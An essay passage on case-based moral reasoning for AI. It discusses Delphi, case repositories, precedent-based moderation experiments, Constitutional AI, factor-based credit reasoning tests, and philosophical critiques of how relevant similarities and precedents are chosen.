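Guarini's cases used a vocabulary of 18 items, whereas Delphi accepts almost any short description in English. It answered, for example, that helping a friend is good but helping a friend spread fake news is not. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, trained Delphi on people's moral judgements of everyday situations. They found that it generalised well to new situations, while off-the-shelf language models of the time did badly and showed unjust biases.

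Its verdicts also seemed to depend on circumstances. It classified killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save your child as okay, and killing a bear to please your child as bad. It classified exploding a nuclear bomb to save your child as wrong, so the same purpose justified one act but not another, as a contextualist would expect. Nobody had to encode these cases in a special notation.

Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 Per Cent of Moral Dilemmas* gave the success rate in its title. How impressive that rate is depends on how many of the cases were easy. If 80 out of 100 test cases were as easy as helping a friend, a program that got all of those right and guessed on the other 20 would also reach about 90%. Contextualists care most about the hard cases, where an overall average can hide failure.

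Small changes in wording could also produce answers that were hard to reconcile. Nautilus reports that Delphi responded "It's disgusting" to "getting a fecal transplant", which is an effective treatment for some diseases, and "It's wrong" to "Do something disgusting". Together, these answers imply that the treatment is wrong. Nobody should draw that conclusion, but Delphi doesn't offer an explanation that would block it, whereas a doctor would say that the procedure is unpleasant but worth having.

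In another example, Delphi rated stabbing someone *with* a cheeseburger as more acceptable than stabbing someone *over* a cheeseburger. Critics pointed out that the first phrase is ambiguous. The cheeseburger may be the weapon, or the victim may be holding it, in which case the stabbing is no better than any other. Delphi ranked the two acts without resolving this ambiguity, whereas a human adviser would ask what had happened.

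*Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) tested Delphi's consistency on a larger scale by giving it psychological questionnaires and using the answers to predict its verdicts on longer stories. The answers showed a strong aversion to using harm as a means and a preference for allowing harm over causing it. The researchers therefore expected Delphi to oppose diverting a runaway streetcar from five workers onto a track with one, but it answered "It's ok."

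This contradiction is less serious than it seems. Under the doctrine of double effect, someone who opposes using harm as a means could still divert the streetcar. Only the preference for allowing harm over causing it is a reason not to pull the switch, and many people who share that preference make an exception here. But people who notice such a mismatch in their own views can discuss it, whereas Delphi produced each answer separately.

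Jiang and colleagues describe Delphi's judgements as descriptive, meaning that they reflect what people think. The critics objected more generally that returning a moral verdict on any situation amounts in practice to telling users what is right. Nautilus quotes the researchers as saying that neither the model nor the demonstration is meant "for providing moral advice for people". They think Delphi would be better used as a component of other AI systems.

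The warning is sensible, but answers such as "It's wrong" do not fit it well. Wording like "most people would call this wrong" would have matched the descriptive aim much better. A user who disagreed would still have had little to argue with, because Delphi does not show which training examples led to its answer. A casuist who called the act wrong would at least have to name the case it resembled.

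### A repository of cases for language models

In *Case Repositories* (2023), Feng, Chen and colleagues at the University of Washington proposed keeping cases in a collection that people and models could consult. They cite the casuists, including Jonsen, among their inspirations. They intended the collection to complement the general principles that AI companies write for their models.

Each case in this collection is a question someone might ask an AI system, and the verdict concerns how the system should reply. Feng and colleagues considered five kinds of reply: a warning that the question violates the content policy, a refusal that refers the user to a professional, a general answer, a specific answer with facts, and a follow-up question. They illustrated the process with legal advice, for which they gathered 33 "seed" cases, many from a Reddit forum. In one, the owner of a mobile game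 company with millions of users asks what its legal strategy should be. The games are free, but the company runs advertisements and sells its users' data.

In the first of the three remaining stages, experts say what their judgement depends on. Twenty legal experts met online in six small workshops in August 2023 and discussed which replies were appropriate. For the game company, they wanted to know where it operated, what kind of data it collected, whether its advertisers also collected data, whether any users were minors, and how it had worded its terms of service.

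Next, a language model writes variations on the seed case. Feng and colleagues asked GPT-4 for three versions: one in which the advertisers collect no data, one in which they collect data but keep it to themselves, and one in which they share it with the company. HYPO could also vary the facts, but only along dimensions its developers had programmed.

Finally, members of the public rate how appropriate each reply is, how likely it is to harm them, and how likely it is to harm others who ask the same question. They can also correct the variations. Feng and colleagues note that a case may make a weak precedent if people have no firm view about it or if it lacks key details. Casuists choose their paradigms on much the same grounds.

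The proposal gives the public a role that METHAD's patients and families never had. It also makes the reasoning easier to examine, because anyone can see, for example, that the experts thought the users' age mattered. But the experts' list limits what the variations can reveal. If the owner is asking because a regulator has just threatened to prosecute, that might well affect which reply is appropriate, but none of the five dimensions covers it.

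The published variations change the owner's question as well as the advertisers' behaviour. In the original case, the owner asks what the legal strategy should "include, consider, or be". In all three variations, the owner asks more narrowly about privacy or data protection, advertising rules and users' consent. If people preferred a detailed answer for the variations, either change might be the reason. Comparing the three variations with each other avoids most of this problem.

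Changing one feature at a time also tells us little about how features combine. With three versions of each of the five dimensions, GPT-4 would need to write 15 variations to cover each dimension separately, but 243 to cover every combination. A contextualist would want at least some of the combinations, because sharing data with advertisers may matter little if every user is an adult but a great deal if many are children.

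### Deciding from precedents on Reddit

In *Case Law Grounding*, Chen and Zhang (2025), two members of the Washington group, test whether precedents help people and language models reach decisions. They first use embeddings, as ProEthica does, to retrieve past cases whose text is close in meaning to the new one. A person or a language model then marks whether each retrieved case applies as a precedent, and the decisions in the chosen precedents determine the new decision. Chen and Zhang don't ask why a case applies, because that would take too much work.

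Chen and Zhang gave people and language models the same two tasks. In the first, 35 people from three Reddit communities decided whether to keep or remove comments on the site, where volunteer moderators enforce each community's rules. In the second, 60 people from a survey platform rated the toxicity of social media posts from 1 to 5. All 60 had seen toxic content before, and Chen and Zhang grouped them by whether they had also been targets of it. Each participant judged ten cases with the help of either 15 retrieved cases or a list of written guidelines.

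Chen and Zhang counted a decision as accurate if it matched the one on record for that community or group. The table shows how many percentage points more accurate the decisions were with precedents than with guidelines.

| Group | Task | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had seen toxic content but not been targets | Toxicity | +16.7 | +23.6 |
| Had seen toxic content and been targets | Toxicity | +19.1 | +20.8 |
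| Coronavirus community | Moderation | +23.3 | +23.9 |
| Games community | Moderation | +16.0 | +32.9 |
| AmItheAsshole community | Moderation | +3.3 | +10.6 |

All the differences favour precedents, and those in the first four rows are statistically significant at the 5% level. The evidence is stronger for the models than for people. At a stricter level of 1%, to allow for the five comparisons, three of the models' results are still significant, while only one of the results for people comes close.

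Precedents plausibly helped because 15 past decisions from the Games community probably show how much swearing it tolerates, which a guideline against offensive comments does not. McLaren and Ashley's point about extensional definition applies here too. Chen and Zhang did not test guidelines and precedents together, so their results cannot show whether adding guidelines to precedents would help further.

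After marking which cases applied, participants also gave their own final decision, and were free to disregard the precedents. More surprisingly, in the first four groups these decisions were not significantly more accurate than those of people who had only the guidelines. Participants departed from the cases they had themselves marked as applicable often enough to lose most of the benefit.

Chen and Zhang conclude that precedents should be binding. That follows if the aim is to reproduce a community's decisions, which is reasonable for a moderator, but it is much less clear for moral judgement. Some participants may have had good reasons to depart from the precedents, perhaps because a comment that looked abusive was a joke between friends. The test scores every such departure as a mistake unless the community had made it too, so it cannot distinguish carelessness from a willingness to revise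 settled cases, which contextualists ask for.

The exception was AmItheAsshole, where people describe their personal conflicts and ask who was in the wrong. Participants there who saw the precedents but made up their own minds did significantly better than the guideline group, by 20 percentage points. Binding participants to the precedents brought no significant gain. Chen and Zhang suspect that the community's tolerance of doubtful comments explains its unusual results. The finding is weak evidence that judgement beats precedent in moral conflicts, because it comes from one small group whose members were deciding which comments to remove, not who had behaved badly.

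The number of retrieved cases had only a modest effect on accuracy. For some groups accuracy levelled off at three or five cases, while for Games it was still improving at ten. Results were erratic when the program retrieved very few cases. If it retrieves only one and that case was decided the wrong way, there is no other precedent to use instead.

### Caputo's case for combining cases and principles

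Chen and Zhang expect rules and precedents to work best together, since most communities already use both. Caputo (2026) argues for the same conclusion in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* by comparing AI models with judges. Caputo, an Oxford researcher, drafted the essay in spring 2024 and later began working with the Washington team, so he is not neutral, though he is critical of their method.

Caputo begins with training on principles. His main example is Anthropic's Constitutional AI, in which an AI system judges a model's outputs by a written list of principles and the model learns from those judgements. He agrees that this method needs far fewer human ratings than older ones, and that the public can read and debate the list, but he doubts that reading it reveals much. A model that learns to be "just" or "fair" will rely on whatever those words have come to mean in its training text. Anthropic's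 researchers found that even one broad principle, roughly to do what is good for humanity, worked surprisingly well, but they admitted that it left the interpretation to the AI.

Cases can supply some of the missing meaning. People may agree that a website should treat children differently from adults even if they disagree about why. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this an incompletely theorised agreement, and Toulmin's commissioners reached many of them. A collection of such agreements would show a model what people accept as fair in particular situations. Caputo thinks this should make the model's behaviour easier to predict.

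But an example does not show which of its features matter. Caputo uses an illustration from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, in which a father takes off his hat before entering a church to show his son how to behave. The son cannot tell from this alone which details to copy, such as which hand his father uses. Sunstein makes the same point about legal cases, which are similar and different in endless ways. The Washington team relies on experts to say which similarities matter. Caputo objects that this brings in the experts' biases and still does not determine how a model will extend the cases to new situations. Removing all doubt would require examples covering almost every possible situation.

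Caputo therefore proposes using cases to give meaning to principles. People would first choose a principle, such as fairness. A language model would invent situations that test it, and people would decide whether each was an example of fairness and explain why. If people who started from different principles reached the same verdict on a case, that case would become a fixed point for the model. Higher-order principles would help with conflicts, for example by protecting the basic rights of minorities against majority opinion. Caputo takes this part from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, whose ideal judge looks for an interpretation that fits past decisions and shows them in the best moral light.

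This is close to the Georgetown model, in which cases and norms can correct each other. It would also preserve people's explanations, which Chen and Zhang's method leaves out. Its weak point is the invention of test cases. Caputo wants the important likenesses to emerge as a language model generates many variations, without experts choosing them in advance. But these variations also depend on the model's training text, and Caputo criticises vague principles for this kind of dependence. If the text seldom connects fairness with, say, the time disabled people spend filling in forms, the model may never generate a case about it. People could add such cases, but only if someone noticed they were missing. Caputo says only experiments can settle which combination works.

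### Credit cards and the number of factors

*Argumentative Reasoning with Language Models on Non-factorized Case Bases* (Fungwacharakorn, Zin and colleagues, December 2025) offers evidence on how well language models reason once they have the precedents. Its experiment used invented credit card applications instead of moral cases. Five possible factors favoured approval, such as a stable job, and five favoured rejection, such as a history of late payments.

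The correct answers came from a formal method that treats precedents as arguments. A precedent is relevant only if the new case has all of its factors. The method starts from a default outcome, which a relevant precedent with the opposite outcome can defeat. Another relevant precedent can defeat that one if it has all the same factors plus at least one more, and a different outcome.

For example, a bank once rejected an applicant with a limited credit history. It approved another with a limited credit history, a low income and a long, stable employment record. A new applicant has a limited credit history and a good relationship with the bank. The second precedent is irrelevant because the new applicant has neither the low income nor the employment record. The first is relevant and nothing defeats it, so under the method in this experiment the bank must reject the application. Under Horty's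 reason model, the bank could approve it, because the good relationship is a new factor in the applicant's favour. The experiment's method doesn't take into account which side a factor favours.

Fungwacharakorn and colleagues compared three ways of using a language model. The first simply showed it ten past cases and a new one and asked for the likely outcome. The second also explained the formal method. The third was a hybrid, in which the model only decided which past cases were relevant and which factors they contained, and an ordinary program worked out the result. They ran 50 sets of cases with each possible default. These are GPT-4o's scores, averaged over the two defaults:

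| Factors in the new case | Simple prompt | Prompt with method | Hybrid | Chance that a past case is relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 57% | 59% | 35% | 6% |
| 7 | 66% | 65% | 45% | 13% |
| 8 | 54% | 50% | 70% | 25% |
| 9 | 48% | 26% | 84% | 50% |
| 10 | 49% | 36% | 97% | 100% |

Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite showed a similar pattern. Fungwacharakorn and colleagues conclude that language models can handle this kind of reasoning when there are few factors, but struggle as the number grows and then need help from a formal program.

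The first half of that conclusion is generous, since guessing between two possible outcomes would be right about half the time, and a score of 57% or 66% is weak evidence that a model can handle the task. The decline is also uneven. With the simple prompt, GPT-4o's score fell from 54% to 18% when the default was rejection, but rose from 60% to 80% when it was approval. A model could produce this split by giving much the same answer whatever the default. Fungwacharakorn and colleagues noticed that the models sometimes just counted the factors for and against an applicant, even when told not to.

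A loan officer might reasonably do the same. The experimenters required past applicants with only good factors to succeed and those with only bad factors to fail, but nothing ensured that decisions about mixed applications were sensible. A model that took late payments as a reason for rejection could therefore lose marks for using its knowledge of banking. The test shows how well the models followed an artificial procedure, but it is much weaker evidence of whether they would treat morally similar people alike. Both models are also old now.

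The rising share of relevant past cases explains the hybrid's improvement more simply than the growing value of formal reasoning does. When the new case contains all ten factors, every past case is relevant, and a model that always answers "relevant" makes no mistakes. With six factors, only about one past case in 16 is relevant. The models were biased towards accepting cases as relevant, so they passed many irrelevant ones to the formal program. It reasoned correctly from the wrong precedents, and at six factors its answers were worse than guesses.

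## How relevant similarities are chosen

The hybrid program in the credit card experiment had a list of ten factors and an exact definition of relevance, and its language model still let in many irrelevant precedents. Moral cases come with neither. Critics of casuistry consider this its basic weakness, and their objection applies to case-based programs as well:

1. Any two cases are alike in countless ways and different in countless ways.
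2. A verdict carries over from one case to another only if they are alike in the ways that matter morally.
3. Deciding which ways matter is itself a moral judgement.
4. Therefore, whoever chooses the features for a program has already given it much of the answer.

If this is right, comparing cases can still be useful, but it begins after people have done much of the moral work.

### How far the argument holds

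The first premise, which comes from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, is that any two things have endlessly many properties in common. *Understanding Similarity* (Hahn and Chater, 1998) illustrates it with a plum and a lawnmower, which both weigh less than 100 kilos, less than 101 kilos, and so on without end. Goodman concluded that calling two things similar means little until someone says in what respect, and that the explanation then comes entirely from that respect.

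People ignore most of these shared properties because they compare things as they picture them, with a limited number of features. Hahn and Chater point out that we still need to know how those features got into the picture. Part of the answer is that a feature's weight depends on the other things being compared. According to the psychologist Amos Tversky, being real does not distinguish one mammal from another, but it matters once the group includes unicorns and mermaids. Weighting features this way is sensible for sorting things, but it is a poor way to weigh moral reasons. If every patient in a hospital's case base is in severe pain, pain will not help a program tell the cases apart, but it is still a reason to treat each patient.

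The second premise is easier to accept, because throwing a bomb out of a restaurant and throwing a guest onto it are alike in almost every way except the ones that matter. General resemblance can still be a useful clue, since cases about the same subject often raise the same issues, but someone has to check that they do.

The third premise is only partly true. Some questions of relevance are factual. Hahn and Chater mention that giving someone a cheque is normally evidence of an intention to fulfil a contract, but not if the chequebook is stolen. Recognising this exception requires knowledge of cheques, not of right and wrong. But no fact about distance can settle whether a stranger's distance from us reduces our duty to help. Disputes that reach ethics committees usually include at least one question of this second kind.

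Features also vary in how much of the answer they supply. Blass and Forbus's program already had a label for whether a harm was a means or a side effect, so it had very little left to learn. But in the example of the patient who would not warn his partner, we knew which side each of the five factors favoured but not which factors mattered more, and under the reason model a precedent still left 18 of the 21 possible combinations open.

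Even so, the objection leaves designers with a dilemma. As Hahn and Chater observe, the better designers know in advance which features matter, the less they need cases. If they don't know, the program has to reason about relevance itself, which requires a lot of general knowledge. Hahn and Chater give the example of a murderer who was his victim's heir. The rules of inheritance entitled him to the money, but the court refused it because nobody should profit from his own wrong. A program with a fixed list of features for inheritance cases would have had nowhere to record the murder. Most of the legal programs that Hahn and Chater discuss either could not represent an unexpected feature or ignored it when they compared cases. One program, CHIRON, could use such a feature in an argument but could not judge its relevance.

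### The choice of paradigm

Arras used the objection against casuists who want to do without principles. A casuist needs norms of relevance, even if unstated, to place a case in one series of precedents rather than another. Arras therefore considers the sorting of cases "theory laden". In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Theory and Bioethics*, he compares casuistry to an engine that needs a steering wheel.

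In one of Arras's examples, a nursing home director wants to find out why patients with Alzheimer's disease refuse to eat, but the patients cannot consent to the research. A casuist might start from the Nazi doctors' hypothermia experiments, a paradigm of research without consent, and list the differences. The Nazis used enslaved prisoners, exposed them to lethal cold and worked in death camps. The director would film patients at meals in a regulated home, with their families' consent and oversight by an ethics committee. Arras suggests that the study may be so far from the paradigm that it is acceptable without the patients' own consent.

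But almost any modern study would look acceptable next to the Nazi experiments. If the casuist starts instead with a researcher who filmed confused patients because they could not object, the missing consent looks much more serious, although nothing about the director's study has changed.

Tomlinson (1994), in *Casuistry in medical ethics*, concludes that casuistry delivers much less than its advocates suppose and shares some weaknesses with the principle-based methods it was meant to replace. Montgomery (1994), in a thesis on abortion arguments that Tomlinson directed, proposes that a group's values may influence which paradigms it selects, and so what it concludes. This is plausible, because someone who starts from the killing of a newborn baby will probably reach a different conclusion from someone who starts from Thomson's violinist.

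Kevin Wildes, a philosopher and Jesuit, doubted that casuistry could survive outside the community that produced it. Catholic casuists shared a set of values and recognised an authority that could interpret difficult cases, whereas a modern secular society has neither. *Can phronesis save the life of medical ethics?* reaches a similar conclusion about practical wisdom (*phronesis* in Greek). If people disagree about which goods are at stake, looking closely at the case is unlikely to lead them to agree.

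Where people do agree, Arras worried that casuists who begin with their society's settled judgements might find it hard to criticise the assumptions behind them. He also thought that comparing one patient with another could encourage bioethicists to neglect wider social questions. If a hospital has too few nurses, for instance, precedents about restraining difficult patients may make restraint look like a problem with patients rather than staffing.

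### Replies from Jonsen and Strong

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jonsen holds that paradigms contain principles, and that these show which features of a new case are relevant. This considered position is more modest than his talk in *Casuistry as methodology in clinical ethics* of letting similarities and differences "dictate" the judgement about a new case. That wording makes relevance sound automatic. Toulmin gave principles a much smaller role than Jonsen did, as reminders of what people had already decided.

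Jonsen can also appeal to shared practice. Medicine has standing concerns, such as the patient's prognosis and preferences, which supply the topics he tells ethicists to examine, so clinicians do not have to choose relevant features from an infinite list. This is a good answer to the charge that the choice is arbitrary, but it accepts the third premise, since the profession has made the moral judgement for the ethicist. It also works least well when the profession's habits are part of the problem.

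Carson Strong defended casuistry against five objections: that it needs a uniformity of views that pluralistic societies lack, that it cannot produce consensus on controversial issues, that it offers no way to criticise intuitions about cases, that different paradigms lead to different conclusions, and that its grounds cannot be stated. He thought that all five failed against his own version of casuistry and four failed against Jonsen's.

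Strong's version deals better with the choice of paradigm. He would compare the nursing home study with at least one paradigm of permissible research and one of impermissible research, so a single extreme example could not settle the matter. He also requires the analyst to name the relevant factors and the principle behind each paradigm, which gives critics something definite to dispute. His version answers the relevance argument less well. Strong says looking at other cases of the same type helps to identify the factors, but someone must first decide which cases are of the same type.

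### Two accurate descriptions of one event

The choice begins even earlier, when someone writes the case down. Arras mentions the withholding of food and fluids that a patient receives through a tube, which people have described both as intentional killing and as the merciful withdrawal of ineffective treatment. Suppose doctors stop feeding a permanently unconscious woman in this way, and she dies. A program has two precedents:

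- A nursing home stopped feeding a resident, which was wrong. The record says that carers stopped his food and water, that he depended on others, and that he died of dehydration.
- Doctors switched off a ventilator, which was permissible. The record says that they withdrew a device, that the patient depended on others, and that he would never regain consciousness.

The program could compare them using a simple version of Tversky's measure of similarity:

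Sim(A, B) = f(A ∩ B) − f(A − B) − f(B − A)

Here f counts features, A ∩ B contains those that the cases share, and the other two terms contain those that only one of them has. The result depends on what the program knows about the woman:

| Description of the woman's case | Similarity to the nursing home | Similarity to the ventilator |
|---|---|---|
| Carers stopped her food and water. She depended on others. She died of dehydration. | 3 | −3 |
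| Doctors withdrew a device. She depended on others. She would never regain consciousness. | −3 | 3 |
| All five of these facts | 1 | 1 |

Every statement in the table is true of her. The first description retrieves a case of fatal neglect, the second retrieves a case of good medical practice, and the complete description produces a tie. Recording more facts doesn't remove the need to choose which ones are relevant. Many people would break the tie by pointing out that the resident in the nursing home wanted to eat, but neither record includes that fact, and someone had to recognise that it was relevant.

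A description can also be more or less abstract. Hahn and Chater discuss *Donoghue v Stevenson*, in which a woman fell ill after drinking ginger beer from a bottle that contained a decomposing snail. A later case about worms does not quite match this one if a lawyer records "a decomposing snail", but it does if the lawyer records "a decomposing animal".

The way a case is described often favours one side without anyone intending it. Arras gives two accounts of a man with drug-resistant tuberculosis in a public hospital in the Bronx. In the short one, the man injects drugs, has HIV, and keeps leaving his room and wandering the corridors, where he could infect others with a potentially lethal disease. The question is whether the staff may lock him in, and the obvious precedents are about quarantine.

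In the longer account, staff had promised him a television and a telephone, and he went looking for them when they did not arrive. His isolation room was very cold and the hospital was short of blankets. Nurses took away his clothes to keep him there, and a guard later handcuffed his hands and feet to the bed. The doctor in charge of him was pregnant and had no protective mask, so she had never seen or spoken to him. The hospital later posted a guard at his door, at a cost of about $100,000 a year, and he then began to refuse some of his drugs. He refused painful injections of one drug into his muscle but accepted it through a vein.

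This account retrieves precedents about the mistreatment of patients and about what hospitals owe their staff. It also suggests giving the patient a warmer room and a telephone, an option that the short account leaves out and that the hospital eventually took. Arras says that the patient then began to cooperate, which slightly overstates the change, because he later started pulling out the drips that delivered the drug. But nobody could have judged whether force was necessary without knowing how little the hospital had tried first.

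Describing a case differently can sometimes settle a dispute. At a conference about a patient in intensive care, the family wanted to wind down aggressive treatment, and some staff objected that the unit existed to provide such treatment. Arras's colleague Nancy Dubler suggested that the case was really about how to offer hospice care inside an intensive care unit, and both sides welcomed the idea. Arras calls this skill moral diagnosis, and thinks no set of rules can capture it.

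### Testing whether a difference matters

Once people have described two cases, they can at least test a proposed difference between them. Paulo (2019), in *Moral Consistency Reasoning Reconsidered*, builds on a method from the philosophers Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar, who drew on psychological research into fast intuition and slow deliberation. The method applies when someone gives opposite verdicts on two cases that seem alike. Paulo uses a famous pair from Peter Singer. In one, you can save a child from drowning in a pond, but you will ruin your new suit. In the other, you can save a starving child in a distant country with money you would otherwise spend on luxuries. The reasoning goes like this:

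1. You respond to each case intuitively. You must save the drowning child, but you don't have to save the starving one.
2. You notice that the cases seem alike although your responses differ, and you look for a difference that could justify this. One candidate is distance.
3. You check the candidate against your intuitions. If distance in itself does not seem to matter, you feel the inconsistency and want to resolve it.
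4. You either revise the response that is harder to defend, as Singer hopes, or suggest another difference. For example, many other people could help the starving child, but only you can reach the pond in time.
5. You test the new suggestion by changing a case. Suppose several other people are standing around the pond and doing nothing. If you must still save the child, the presence of other possible helpers does not excuse you. You then return to the first step with the revised pair.

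This method is much better than just asserting that two cases are alike. It makes people decide whether each difference matters, one at a time, and it produces the "what if" reasoning that Truth-Teller's graders found missing from the program. But differences that don't matter separately may matter together. The changed pond case leaves out the fact that there will be another starving child tomorrow. The method can handle this objection if someone thinks of it, perhaps with a pond where a new child is drowning every morning.

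Paulo also wants people to express what they learn as a rule that can guide later cases. When a new case requires an exception, he adopts two conditions from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. The new rule must be the old one with a further condition added, and it must still justify the verdict in the old case. Suppose the rule from the pond is "save a life if it requires only a small sacrifice". Someone could add "unless you have already made many such sacrifices", and the rule would still require a first rescue. But someone could also add "unless the child is foreign", provided that the child in the pond was not. Raz's conditions keep the rule consistent with the precedent, but they don't determine whether the exception is a good one. Paulo still depends on the intuitive check in the third step to decide that.

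Intuitions about relevance can also depend on whom people regard as one of their own. Paulo discusses Jan Baalsrud, a Norwegian resistance fighter who reached a family's door snow-blind and close to death during the Nazi occupation. The mother thought they had to surrender him, because the Nazis would murder them all if they found him. Her son Marius asked what she would want another family to do if *he* were the fugitive. She could see no relevant difference between the two cases and decided to help. Paulo acknowledges that she might not have done so if she had not seen Jan as a fellow Norwegian. She could apply the method again to ask whether nationality matters, but only if the question occurred to her.

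Paulo accepts that people need some idea of what is morally relevant before they can describe a case. In Jan's case, someone guided by "help those who are in danger" would treat different facts as important than someone guided by "protect your family." Consistency reasoning can correct a person's sense of relevance only if they already have one.

### Middle theory

If people bring norms of relevance to every case, they might do better to examine those norms openly. Vazquez and Webster (2024), in *Case-Based Reasoning in Educational Ethics*, argue for this in teacher training, in response to a popular method in which teachers discuss realistic dilemmas without first studying any ethical theory. What teachers notice then depends on who takes part in the discussion, and a group whose members all share the same politics may never seriously consider the opposing view.

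People may also think they agree when they do not. Vazquez and Webster imagine teachers discussing whether transgender students' access to bathrooms is a suitable topic for a school debate. Two of them say teachers should be neutral, but one means keeping politics out of the classroom and the other means presenting both sides. A program that recorded "favours neutrality" for both would wrongly treat them as sharing a reason.

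Vazquez and Webster's alternative comes from the Kantian philosopher Barbara Herman. Herman noticed that people cannot apply Kant's test of whether an action is permissible unless they can already describe the action in a morally appropriate way. They learn to do this from their upbringing and communities, which teach them "rules of moral salience" that pick out the parts of a situation that need moral attention. The rules are defeasible, and every community has the task of improving its own. "Middle theory", which lies between a general moral theory and the decision in a particular case, examines such rules in the circumstances where people use them.

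On this approach, a teacher might read about different ideas of equality before discussing a real dilemma, such as whether to authorise a charter school in Minnesota whose pupils are all Somali-American. She would not try to deduce an answer from utilitarianism. "A segregated school" and "a school that serves a minority culture" both describe the school accurately. Knowing why people value integration, and why some communities value separate institutions, would help her see what each description leaves out.

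Middle theory accepts the third premise of the relevance argument. The judgement about relevance is a moral one, so people should state it and let others criticise it. It is harder to know what should correct a community's rules of salience. Herman would correct them by the Kantian principle that we must treat people as ends in themselves. Vazquez and Webster want to avoid depending on one disputed theory, so they leave teachers to look for the best fit between the teachers' own principles and judgements about cases. Colleagues who share a blind spot could find an excellent fit and keep the blind spot, although reading outside authors should make this less likely.

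### Whether tests show that a model can notice

Language models can read a case without a hand-built hierarchy like Truth-Teller's, so they might be able to identify the relevant features themselves. Most tests do not show whether they can. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluated the moral competence of language models, and almost all of them used scenarios that already highlighted the morally relevant features. Snoswell and colleagues compare this to doing 99% of the work for the model and testing it on the last 1%.

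They found one possible exception, a 2021 project by Dan Hendrycks and others, in which models play text-based adventure games and have to pick out what matters from the game's events. About a third of the papers did examine how models weigh relevant features, though some only indirectly, by changing a scenario and seeing how the answer changed. Only three tested whether a model could tell that it needed more information. The clearest example was ClarifyDelphi, a system that asks questions about a situation before anyone judges it.

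In the tuberculosis case, a model given only the short account could write an excellent answer about liberty and public health, but it could not discover that the man was cold. In a proper test, the model would receive his full chart, including the drug doses and laboratory results, and be asked what the staff should do next. It would have to pick out the missing telephone and the painful injections from hundreds of irrelevant facts.

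Snoswell and colleagues mention one step in this direction, an experiment Kilov and others published in 2025. When the researchers used ordinary vignettes, the language models generally did better than people without expertise in ethics. When they hid the relevant features among irrelevant details, several models did significantly worse than people. Current models are far more capable, so the scores may be out of date. But the reversal is good evidence that success on tidy scenarios does not guarantee success when the relevant features are harder to find.

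Even in that experiment, the models were told that there was a moral question to answer. Snoswell and colleagues also want to see whether a model recognises one unprompted. They suggest using the unedited records that AI agents produce as they work, rather than excerpts showing only the moment when something goes wrong.

### Similarity learned from data

A program that learns similarity from data needs no list of features, so it may seem to escape the relevance argument. Psychologists have long had a method of this kind. They ask people how alike various things are, and a statistical procedure then gives each thing a position in a space, so that the distances between positions match the answers. The distance between items i and j is

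d_ij = (Σₘ |x_im − x_jm|ʳ)^(1/r)

where x_im is the position of item i on dimension m, and r = 2 gives ordinary straight-line distance. The researchers do not have to know the dimensions in advance. But as Hahn and Chater explain, the procedure recovers what the participants considered relevant. If tired nurses rated how alike their patients were, one dimension might turn out to be how much trouble each patient caused.

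Embeddings also place cases in a space, but their positions come from patterns in an enormous amount of text. Millions of writers and the designers who chose the training text still determine which features count as relevant, but nobody can tell from the numbers which features those are. If most of those writers described ending tube feeding as starvation, a program might place it close to neglect. Delphi's sensitivity to wording suggests that this is a real risk.

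Designers can look for such problems by rewording a case without changing its facts, which should leave the retrieved precedents the same. They can also change one important fact while keeping the wording almost identical, which should change the precedents retrieved. Writing the second test, however, still requires someone to make a moral judgement about which facts are important.

It would be unfair to reject learned similarity just because its origins are hidden, since Herman's account implies that people also learn what to notice from an upbringing they did not choose and can't fully describe. A nurse can explain why she thought a patient was being difficult, though, and may change her mind when she learns that his room was freezing. A language model can explain its verdict too, but none of the 69 papers investigated whether a model's stated justification was the real basis for its verdict.

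Because a description of a case favours one side, designers could have a language model write several accurate descriptions, each from the point of view of a different person involved, and retrieve precedents for each. If the precedents conflicted, the user would know which facts to argue about. This would have helped with the woman on the feeding tube, because all the relevant facts were available. It would have helped less with the man in isolation if the model had only his doctor's notes, because the doctor had never spoken to him.

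## Whether past moral decisions have authority

People who agree on which similarities matter can still disagree about an old verdict. In the example used to illustrate the reason model, a clinician promised to keep a patient's infection secret but then warned the patient's partner. Suppose a colleague has a patient whose situation is the same in every relevant respect, and thinks the first clinician was wrong to break the promise. Under the reason model, the colleague must still warn this patient's partner. Judges accept constraints like this as part of their job, but it is less obvious why anyone making a moral decision should do what they believe is wrong because someone else decided an earlier case that way.

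### Precedents that bind and precedents that inform

In *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy), Grant Lamond distinguishes two kinds of authority that a past decision can have. It has theoretical authority if there is good reason to think it correct, perhaps because experienced people made it with plenty of time and evidence. It has practical authority if it helps to settle what the law is, so that later courts must follow it even if it was a mistake. Lamond observes that individuals rarely treat their own past decisions as having practical authority. They use them as short cuts, and reconsider the matter if they begin to doubt one.

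Larry Alexander, who prefers the strict rule model to Horty's, makes a similar distinction. In *Ordinary Reason Applied to Law*, Alexander and Sherwin (2012) accept only two models of common-law reasoning as plausible. In the "natural" model, judges look for the best outcome, all things considered, and give earlier decisions only the weight they naturally have. In the "rule" model, judges treat the rules that earlier courts announced as binding. Under the natural model, the second clinician would treat the first one's decision as a colleague's opinion, consider whether anyone had relied on it, and then decide. Under the rule model, the second clinician would apply the first one's rule and warn the partner.

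Alexander, in *Bad Beginnings*, denies that analogy offers a third way, arguing that precedents can justifiably constrain later decisions only to the extent that they lay down rules. Driving a Toyota at 65 miles per hour is like driving an Acura at 65 and unlike driving a Honda at 50, but only because of a rule about driving at 55. If he is right, a paradigm case without a rule can inform a casuist's judgement but not bind it. Horty's model is an attempt to show otherwise. Lawyers have not settled the dispute, and Capps (2026), in *The Holistic Theory of Precedent*, notes that courts and scholars still debate which parts of a decision carry authority, who has to respect it, and what defeats that obligation.

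Past moral decisions can inform later ones. Anyone who claims that they are also binding would have to show that the reasons for making legal precedents binding apply to morality too.

### Equal treatment

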